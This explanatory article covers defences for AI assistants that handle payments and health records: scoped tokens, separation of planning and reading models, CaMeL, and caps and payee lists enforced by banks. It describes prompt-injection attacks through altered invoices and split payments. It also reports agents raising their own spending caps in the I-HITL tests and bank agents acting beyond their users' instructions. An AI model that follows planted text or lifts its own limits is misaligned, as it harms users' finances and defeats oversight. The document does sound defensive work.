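Some users will approve the wrong action however good the confirmation screen is, because they can't check whether a cheaper filter has really sold out or whose account number is on an invoice. Developers, banks and hospitals can reduce the harm from such mistakes by restricting what the assistant can do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave this idea its usual name, least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the main benefit is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Restricting privileges works equally well when an outsider caused the error.

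The builder's bill needs surprisingly little access:

| Permission | Does the task need it? | What a misled assistant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read this invoice | Yes | Copy the stranger's account number |
| Prepare one payment from the current account | Yes | Propose sending £480 to the stranger |
| Search the whole mailbox | No, if the user selects the invoice | Read more planted text |
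| See every balance and transaction | No | Reveal her finances, if it can also send data out |
| Save or change payees | No | Redirect later payments to the builder |
| Move money out of savings | No | Propose a much larger theft |

The assistant needs the first two permissions for perhaps ten minutes. If it doesn't have the other four, the thief can't reach her savings or next month's payments. He can still get the £480, because paying an invoice requires reading it and preparing a payment.

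Debenedetti and colleagues evaluated a defence that limits the model's tools in AgentDojo, their simulated test of prompt injection. The model first chose the tools that the user's task required, and the software removed the rest before the model read any outside text. With this defence, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's. Paying a bill is a typical example of such a task.

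### Tokens in place of passwords

A password can't enforce any of the distinctions in the table. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, an assistant that logs in with one also leaves no separate record of its actions and undermines login checks that rely on a second piece of evidence, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

Revocable tokens solve this part of the problem. Most services issue them through a standard called OAuth, which works roughly as follows:

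1. The assistant sends the user to her bank's own login page, along with a list of the permissions it wants. These permissions are called scopes.
2. She logs in there, so the assistant never receives her password, and she accepts or refuses the request.
3. The bank gives the assistant a short-lived code, which it exchanges for an access token.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the bank checks whether the token's scopes cover it.
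5. The token stops working when it expires or when she withdraws her permission.

The fourth step limits what a misled assistant can do. Ordinary software at the bank makes the decision without reading the invoice, so planted text can't affect the outcome. If the token allows only reading, an attempt to pay produces an error message.

The bank can also issue separate tokens for reading and paying. An assistant that tracks household spending could keep the reading token all year and receive the payment token only when the user wants to pay something. On any other day, the assistant would be unable to propose a payment through the bank, even if a text misled it.

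This technology is already widely used for reading data. FDX, a North American standards body for financial data, says in its announcement *As AI Agents Get Involved in Financial Data Sharing* (2026) that more than 114 million customer accounts are connected through its standard interfaces. In April 2026, FDX began work on how AI agents should use such connections. Some banks had already built their own. The digital bank Grasshopper and its software supplier Narmi (2025) announced a connection that lets business customers query their accounts through ChatGPT or Claude, using OAuth and new read-only functions.

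### One health permission, decoded

Health records have a more detailed system of scopes called SMART on FHIR. FHIR is a standard format that divides a medical record into types of entry, such as observations, prescriptions and documents. SMART adds rules for granting apps access to them through OAuth. A typical scope looks like this:

`patient/Observation.rs`

The first part, `patient`, restricts access to one patient's record. `Observation` covers measurements such as lab results and blood pressure readings. The letters after the dot give the permitted operations, here reading and searching. The other possible letters are `c` for create, `u` for update and `d` for delete.

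An assistant with this scope alone can compare a patient's cholesterol results over five years. It can't see her prescriptions or add a false result to her record. The standard also allows filters that restrict access to, for example, laboratory results, if the record system supports filtering.

The assistant needs `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` to read the prescriptions of the man whose blood pressure tablets went to a thief's address. If it lacks permission to update the `Patient` entry, which contains his address, a fake pharmacy notice can't lead it to change the address in his medical record. But this wouldn't protect him if the pharmacy's renewal form requires a delivery address each time, because the assistant would have to fill in that field to renew the prescription.

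Scopes describe types of data better than purposes. Access to documents may cover both a dermatologist's letter and a psychiatrist's notes, and a scope can't specify that the assistant may use a heart-rate reading for a training plan but not send it to an insurer. An app can also request `patient/*.rs`, where the asterisk stands for every type of entry, so a patient may grant broad access even though the system allows much narrower requests.

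### Permissions that end with the task

Access tokens usually expire quickly, but many apps can keep their access longer because they also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. US certification rules have required health record systems to give certain apps refresh tokens that last at least three months. This is convenient for an app that charts a patient's blood sugar every morning, but an assistant answering one question about a lab result needs far less access.

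A permission could instead expire when the task ends. Suppose the woman pays her bills once a month and each session takes ten minutes. A payment permission limited to these sessions would be active for two of the 8,760 hours in a year. That would prevent nearly all attacks that arrive at random times, such as a planted email that the assistant reads while looking for a restaurant booking.

But the altered invoice enters the conversation when she wants to pay the builder, so the permission is active. Expiry therefore protects her much better against unrelated planted text than against a false detail in the bill.

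If the model decides which permissions a task needs after reading the invoice, an outsider may influence that decision, so the software should set the permissions from the user's request alone. Each new permission may require another question, and frequent questions can make users less careful. It therefore makes sense to grant harmless reading permissions for longer and ask only about permissions that can move money or disclose records.

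### Keeping the reader away from the payment

An assistant with few permissions is still at risk if the same model reads the invoice and controls the payment. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees. In the most restrictive, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. This is very safe, but such an assistant couldn't read an invoice.

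Other designs are better suited to paying bills. In one, the assistant decides on its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. In another, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model has access to the tools but never sees outside text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them as placeholders whose contents the first model cannot read.

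For the builder's bill, the first model might write this plan:

1. Open the invoice.
2. Have the second model extract the account number and store it as X.
3. Prepare a payment of £480 to X.

The first model never receives the value of X. If the invoice also contains a hidden instruction to transfer money from savings, only a model that can't make transfers reads it. But X still contains the stranger's account number, so the stranger has changed a value in the plan, though not its steps.

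*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed partly to close this gap. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the assistant looks up Bob's email address in meeting notes. An attacker who changes the address in the notes can have the document sent to himself, even if the assistant follows the original plan exactly.

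In CaMeL, the first model turns the user's request into a small program. Separate software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may receive it. The labels stay with the values through later steps. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against security rules that a person wrote in advance.

A bank could require a payee's account number to come from the user or her saved payees. X is labeled "invoice", so the software would stop the payment or ask her about it. This question is more useful than an ordinary confirmation because it can show her that the number came only from the invoice. But she still has to find out whether the account belongs to the builder, and she will get the same question for every honest tradesperson she pays for the first time.

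CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, so the protection moderately reduced the number of completed tasks, by about one in twelve. With CaMeL, the models also had to process almost three times as much text for the median task. Some tasks, such as doing whatever the landlord asks for in an email, are hard to plan in advance because the next step depends on what a document says.

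Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues claim that CaMeL is provably secure, but the guarantee covers only the rules written for it. If nobody has written a rule about payees, CaMeL will pay a stranger. It also doesn't aim to prevent an outsider's text from distorting a summary that the user reads.

Separation reduces performance much more for assistants that click and type on a screen. They normally look at each page to decide what to do next, and the page is outside text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan, including alternative branches, before it saw the screen. On a standard test of computer tasks, the best models retained at most 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could also alter the screen to make the assistant take a legitimate but unintended branch of the plan.

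This gives banks a reason to offer assistants a dedicated connection for any payments they allow. A payment request with a few labelled fields is fairly easy to separate from the text that influenced it. It is much harder to secure an assistant this way when it operates the bank's website in a browser.

### The restrictions of October 2026

Large US banks have mostly made such connections read-only. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in just any outside agent because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. According to National Law Review, the bank doesn't allow third parties to obtain customers' credentials and log in for them, but customers can share balances and other data through services such as Plaid.

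According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, Citi similarly prohibits outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or making transactions directly in its digital banking platforms, but customers can still grant limited, read-only access through certain providers.

The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents, including Meta's Muse, but is developing a connection that would let outside assistants retrieve balances and do research. The connection will use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to tools. As IBTimes UK points out, the protocol doesn't itself make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to impose that limit through the permissions it sets.

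In *Scoop*, an October 22 report for Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that major banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts, and that some agents appeared to be acting independently of their users' instructions. Her sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told her the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

Two people familiar with the situation confirmed part of this account to Reuters, saying that banks were blocking agents from operating and making transactions in customers' accounts, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The claim that agents had exceeded their instructions came from Axios's sources. An industry source also cautioned that a transaction can't be considered unauthorised if the customer shared her login, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking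 third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in the activity that Axios and Reuters described. Mills told CBS News that the agents weren't emptying accounts. In one of the unapproved actions, an agent called a bank to make a complaint the account holder hadn't requested. The published examples involve shared passwords and assistants that overstepped, but none includes a planted transaction.

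The scale is hard to judge. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the weekly number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" and said it was small because few people used agents for their finances. That count leaves out any agents Schwab failed to recognise. Muse had more than 10 million downloads, according to *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times.

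Under terms effective November 24, Wells Fargo instead let customers use agents at their own risk and treated every transaction an agent initiated as authorised. National Law Review describes a similar provision in a JPMorgan agreement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. A bank can't use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so these terms may not settle every dispute. They still give a bank another argument against a customer whose assistant paid a thief, and they don't make the theft less likely.

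### The dispute over read-only access

David Sacks, whose distinction between authorised and rogue agents shaped the public debate, thinks banks should support agents that act for their users. In a post quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he gave the example of American Express, an approved connection in Muse, where he said customers can grant, limit and revoke the agent's access. He called read-only access a sensible interim step and acknowledged that full access with a user's own login carries a different kind of risk.

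The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, replied in effect that a user's permission doesn't make an agent safe. According to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, the institute warned that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account, and judged agents' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough". It concluded that agents shouldn't have access to financial accounts yet.

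Planted transactions support the banks on this point because they come from authorised assistants. But an assistant can empty an account only if its access allows it. The institute's warning is a strong argument against sharing passwords, but a much weaker one against a token that allows a single payment of £480. Sacks also wants caution about passwords, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether banks should already offer narrow, revocable permissions to pay.

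Read-only access stops the assistant from paying from the account, but it doesn't prevent leaks or misleading advice. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An assistant with a read-only bank connection and an email account has all three. As an example of misleading advice, text planted for two cents produced a false login message in bunq's app.

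The woman with the builder's bill might not be safer. If her assistant can't prepare payments, she may ask it for the builder's bank details and type the stranger's account number into her banking app herself. She would lose the same £480, although it would count as direct payment fraud. But she would have another chance to notice that the number is wrong, and the bank could check the name she typed.

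She would also lose much of what she wanted from an assistant, since it could tell her a bill was due but not pay it. Some users might respond by giving an agent a payment card or moving to another bank. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller US banks do let agents access accounts.

Banks may also be keeping agents out because an agent could automatically move customers' spare cash from checking accounts, which pay a US average of 0.1% interest, into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. Even at the lower rate, a customer who moved $10,000 would earn about $320 more a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings, according to an analysis by the chief economist of the investment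 firm Apollo that The Paypers summarises.

This doesn't show that the security concerns are a pretext, because a bank would have blocked Muse in October whether it feared only fraud or only losing deposits. The Apollo economist also argues that cheap deposits fund lending, so the public has some interest in them too. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving customers' spare cash, which suggests that the bank objects less to automatic transfers than to outsiders controlling them.

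The banks' next decisions may be more informative. A transfer to a customer's own savings account at another bank carries little fraud risk once someone has verified that she owns it, but it takes deposits away from her current bank. A payment to a new builder carries more fraud risk and hardly affects deposits overall. If a bank let agents prepare payments to new builders but not transfers to customers' own accounts elsewhere, the policy would be hard to explain by security alone.

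Several projects could make wider access possible. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal to companies that an agent is acting for a customer. Singapore's central bank plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol, and The Business Times describes the current restrictions as a way to buy time for such work. These protocols could help a bank distinguish the woman's assistant from a thief's software, but they wouldn't reveal that her assistant had copied the account number from an altered invoice.

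US rules on data sharing are also unsettled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule in 2024 that would have required banks to share data through secure interfaces, but a court blocked enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. According to National Law Review, the outcome will probably influence how banks treat agents, and banks should decide whether to offer their own access route, with separate permissions and limits for each agent.

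## Limits on amounts, payees and timing

A permission determines what kind of action an assistant can take, such as preparing a payment, while an action limit restricts how much it can pay, to whom, how often and how soon. Narrow permissions can't stop the builder's £480 from going to the thief, but a rule that the assistant may pay only accounts the woman has saved herself could stop it, even if she never read the confirmation.

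### Kinds of limit

UK banks already enforce several limits together for variable recurring payments, in which a customer lets another company make payments of varying size from her account. Under Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), part of the UK's technical standards for such services, she agrees to a fixed payee, a maximum per payment, a maximum per period (such as a day or a month) and, if she wants one, an expiry date. She approves these limits once, through her bank's security check. Later payments within the limits normally need no further approval, and the bank must reject any outside them. Plaid's *What are Variable Recurring Payments VRPs* describes an additional limit of five payments a minute under one consent.

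If the woman's assistant paid her gas bill this way, no planted text could redirect the money. Paying the builder this way would be riskier, because the assistant might set up the payments with the account number from the altered invoice.

Banks could apply similar rules to any payment an assistant prepares:

| Rule for the assistant | What happens to the altered £480 invoice | Cost to an honest user |
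|---|---|---|
| At most £1,000 per payment | The payment goes through | She pays larger bills herself |
| At most £1,000 per day | The payment goes through, but a third one like it would fail | Her bills may not all fit into one day |
| Saved payees only | The bank refuses the stranger's account | She adds each new tradesperson herself |
| A one-day wait for new payees | She has a day to phone the builder | The builder waits a day longer |
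| A separate account with £300 in it | The payment fails | The builder's real bill fails too |

With a list of saved payees, the woman has to check the builder's account number only once, when she adds him to the list, perhaps by phoning him. The list then protects all her later payments to him. This works only if the assistant can't add payees. If it could copy a new account number from an invoice and ask her to save it, the thief would try to get her to approve that instead.

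A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the payment. The bank could tell her that her first payment to this account will leave tomorrow, but she would still have to phone the builder to learn that the account number is wrong.

The separate account is the simplest of these limits, because the bank only has to refuse payments when the money runs out. The limit fails if the account has an overdraft or refills automatically from her main account.

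A single-use card number has a similar effect for shopping. The card issuer accepts one charge up to a set amount and refuses any later ones. A shop that had slipped a monthly refill plan into the water filter order couldn't charge the card for the refills, though it might still bill the user.

### Calculating the expected loss

The effect of a cap is easy to compare with that of a better confirmation. On average, an attacker takes

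expected loss = n × p × u × min(a, c) × (1 − r),

where n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that the assistant proposes the payment, u is the chance that the user approves it, a is the amount, c is the cap and r is the share of the money that she recovers. The expression min(a, c) means the smaller of the amount and the cap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant reads 20 planted texts, each with a 5% chance of leading it to propose a £2,000 payment, and that nobody recovers any money. The values of u are the unsafe approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, which were 55% with their shortest screen and 24.2% with their best one.

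| Protection | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short confirmation | 20 × 0.05 × 0.55 × £2,000 | £1,100 |
| Better confirmation | 20 × 0.05 × 0.242 × £2,000 | £484 |
| Short confirmation and a £200 cap | 20 × 0.05 × 0.55 × £200 | £110 |
| Better confirmation and a £200 cap | 20 × 0.05 × 0.242 × £200 | £48.40 |

In this example the cap reduces the expected loss more than the better screen does, and it works even when the user isn't paying attention. But a £200 cap would also block the builder's real bill. If she raised it to £500 to pay him, the expected loss with the short confirmation would be £275, and the cap wouldn't stop the altered £480 invoice. Caps are therefore much better at preventing large thefts than thefts the size of an ordinary payment.

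The formula also slightly overstates the risk, because it is based on an attacker who asks for exactly the amount the cap allows. If he doesn't know about the cap and asks for £2,000, the bank refuses and he gets nothing. But he may be able to guess the cap if most customers keep the bank's standard setting.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an AI agent that sent cryptocurrency worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. This was reportedly a mistake rather than an attack. A payment cap would have worked equally well in either case, because software can compare a payment with a limit regardless of why the assistant proposed it.

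### Splitting the sum

An attacker can get around a cap on single payments by asking for several. Suppose the text that led the assistant to propose £2,000 now leads it to propose ten payments of £200, and the user approves each with a 55% chance. The expected loss is

20 × 0.05 × 10 × 0.55 × £200 = £1,100,

the same as without a cap. Ten requests in a row might make her suspicious, but an attacker could present them as instalments.

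A daily cap of £200 stops this, because the bank refuses every payment after the first one she approves. One successful text then costs her £200 that day, compared with an average of £110 for a single request. The loss is higher because she is almost certain to approve at least one of the ten requests if she judges each independently (1 − 0.45^10, or more than 99.9%).

The cap has to cover all payees together, or the attacker could get around it by splitting payments among ten accounts. A cap of £200 a day would still let him take £1,400 a week. A monthly cap would reduce the total further, and the UK standard requires banks to support several such limits in one consent.

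Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested this kind of attack on a simulated cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker led the assistant into 20 to 30 trades, each losing about 1.8% of its value, too little to break the wallet's rule for single transactions. Without any protection, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. A $5,000 limit on total losses per session kept the gain below $4,800, though the attacker could have started again in a new session.

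Legitimate transactions also used up the budget, because ordinary fees counted as losses. In a separate test of 200 harmless transactions over five sessions, the budget blocked nine.

### Testing lists of known payees

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested payee lists using attempts from a public contest with prizes, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's payment assistant into sending money to accounts its rules didn't allow. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attempts on 14 models, with and without a separate program that checked each transfer against a list of approved payees and a cap on the amount.

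In the three versions of the bank that had such lists, the assistants paid a forbidden account in 140 of 76,842 runs without the program and in none of 69,297 with it. 25,370 of the protected runs still included a successful payment, so the program wasn't blocking everything. Most of the 140 failures involved forged evidence that the payee had already passed a check. Such forgeries don't affect the program because it only checks whether the account is on a list.

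Uchibeke's company makes the specification the program follows, so it has an interest in the result. The zero is also unsurprising, because a working list should refuse any account not on it. The more useful finding is that the program kept working when the models were deceived. Uchibeke didn't test honest requests, so the results don't show how many legitimate payments the lists would have blocked.

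Ghosh's scripted tests included honest requests. A fixed list of approved payees and services blocked 100 of 140 harmful transactions and allowed 100 of 120 harmless ones. It blocked the other 20 harmless transactions because they used a legitimate service that wasn't on the list.

In a smaller experiment, Ghosh had language models operate the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each did ten tasks, six of which contained planted text. Nobody approved the transactions, so the experiment measured what the models proposed and which proposals the software refused.

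| Planted text | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A false invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| A fake trading service | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| A demand for an extra fee | Traded without paying the fee | Declined the whole task |
| A fraudulent giveaway | Declined | Tried to take part, but a safety filter stopped it |
| A request to hand over control of funds | Declined | Tried to comply, but a safety filter stopped it |
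| A fake service for moving money between blockchains | Proposed the deposit | Proposed the deposit |

The models themselves resisted eight of the twelve attacks. A filter in the software that ran the smaller model stopped two more, and the list blocked both deposits to the fake service. Ghosh had told the models truthfully that they were working in a test environment, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money.

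A deposit to the fake service looks exactly like a deposit to a real one. In the scripted version, a language model that reviewed the transactions approved every such deposit it saw, even with a preview of the effects. The list stopped the deposit because nobody had approved the service, but it would also refuse an honest service that nobody had added yet. Ghosh notes that protection against this attack therefore depends on the quality of the list.

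### Limits the assistant cannot raise

A limit written only into an assistant's instructions, such as "never spend more than £200", is weak protection because planted text can lead the model to break it. The bank, card issuer or wallet has to enforce the limit, and the assistant must not be able to change it.

The second requirement is easy to overlook. A bank might enforce a cap perfectly and ask the user to approve any increase, but send the request somewhere the assistant can answer it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, found a weakness of this kind in a commercial cryptocurrency wallet. When the spending cap blocked a task, nine of ten models raised their own cap in at least one of 20 runs, with no attacker involved. In a test with an attacker, five of the ten raised the cap and paid an impostor.

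Breckenridge and colleagues propose making human approval "inalienable", meaning that the assistant can't remove it even if it controls the user's computer. Their definition requires that the service accept a genuine approval from an honest user, and that nobody be able to make it accept an approval the user didn't give.

They prove that this is impossible if the user can reach the service only through a computer the assistant controls, because the service can't distinguish the user's messages from the assistant's. The approval has to involve something the assistant can't reach, such as a separate phone. That device also has to prove to the service that it created the secret key used for the approval. Their prototype uses a phone app, where the user approves by pressing a button or using a fingerprint or face scan.

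This guarantees that a person raised the limit, but not that she understood why. Breckenridge and colleagues do not address whether people read such requests. If the assistant tells the woman that she needs a higher limit to pay the builder, she may well approve it on her phone. A bank could therefore let customers lower a limit immediately but delay any increase by a day, and restore the old limit after the payment.

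Some limits cannot be changed once they are set. For transfers between a customer's own accounts, Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* says that nobody can change the payee after the customer consents. If she withdraws consent through the company that makes the payments, the company must obtain a new consent, which she confirms at her bank.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also lets users limit what an assistant can buy in their absence. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user approves conditions in advance, such as a budget, on a screen she can trust, and the purchase has to meet them.

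But the protocol can enforce only the limits that a developer includes. Louck and colleagues found that one of the protocol's two sample shopping assistants sets a range of amounts and a list of allowed payees, while the other sets no limits, and that the software finds no violation when a list is empty. The assistant without limits handles purchases that the user confirms herself. If she approved a planted transaction in that sample, no cap would limit its amount.

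### Limits for health actions

A pharmacy or record system can enforce similar rules. It might send renewals requested by an assistant only to the address on file, refuse the assistant's requests for controlled drugs, reject renewals requested too soon, or share records only with clinics the patient has saved. It can also require a clinician's signature for new orders.

The first rule would have protected the man whose blood pressure tablets went to a thief. The pharmacy would refuse the new address, and if he had really moved, he would change it himself by phone or in the pharmacy's app. Refusing to renew prescriptions for controlled drugs, as Utah's renewal system does, wouldn't have helped him.

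Caps are much less useful for medical records than for money. Stealing £200 does a tenth of the damage of stealing £2,000, but a single page can reveal a diagnosis. Restricting who can receive records is therefore more important than restricting the number of pages. A cap can still limit how many patients a single mistake affects, for example by allowing a hospital's assistant to send only one patient's record at a time.

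*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of the problem with counting. An assistant is allowed to send one message per task. Planted text leads it to send a secret before the reply the user wanted, so the secret uses up the allowance and the software blocks the reply. If the assistant sends the reply before reading any outside text, the software blocks the secret instead. That order often isn't possible, because a reply usually depends on the message it answers.

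### Objections to limits

A known payee isn't always safe. A thief may have taken over the builder's real account, or the builder may overcharge. A shop on the list may sell gift cards that are as useful to a thief as cash. Uchibeke similarly points out that an approved recipient doesn't prove that a payment was legitimate. In Ghosh's scripted tests, the fixed list missed 40 harmful transactions. All of them involved approved services or payees, and the attacker changed the conditions between the check and the transaction.

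*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, notes that a transfer to a payee in the customer's history can pass even if its reference text contains private data. Payee lists are still worthwhile, because getting onto one, or taking over an account already on it, is much harder than sending an invoice. They work best with a cap on amounts, which limits the loss if a listed payee turns out to be dishonest.

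People also raise limits that get in their way. A user who has had three legitimate payments refused may set her daily cap to £10,000 and forget to lower it. Temporary increases and a starting cap based on her usual bills both help. If she normally pays up to £600 a month through the assistant, a monthly cap of £700 would rarely block a payment she wants to make.

Delays can do harm when a payment is urgent. Someone with a burst pipe may need to pay a new plumber today, and a traveller may need medicine sent to a hotel. But a rule for the assistant doesn't have to apply to its user, so she could make the payment herself in her bank's app, with a name check and the bank's other usual safeguards. This would be less convenient in an emergency, but that seems acceptable if most of her payments go to people she has paid before.

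An assistant may also treat a budget as permission to spend it. Wu and colleagues saw assistants justify unexpected fees this way, but found no clear association between setting an explicit budget and whether assistants went ahead after raising a concern. A bank can reduce the risk by keeping its cap out of the text the assistant reads. The assistant would then work from what the user asked it to buy, and would learn of the cap only if the bank refused a payment.
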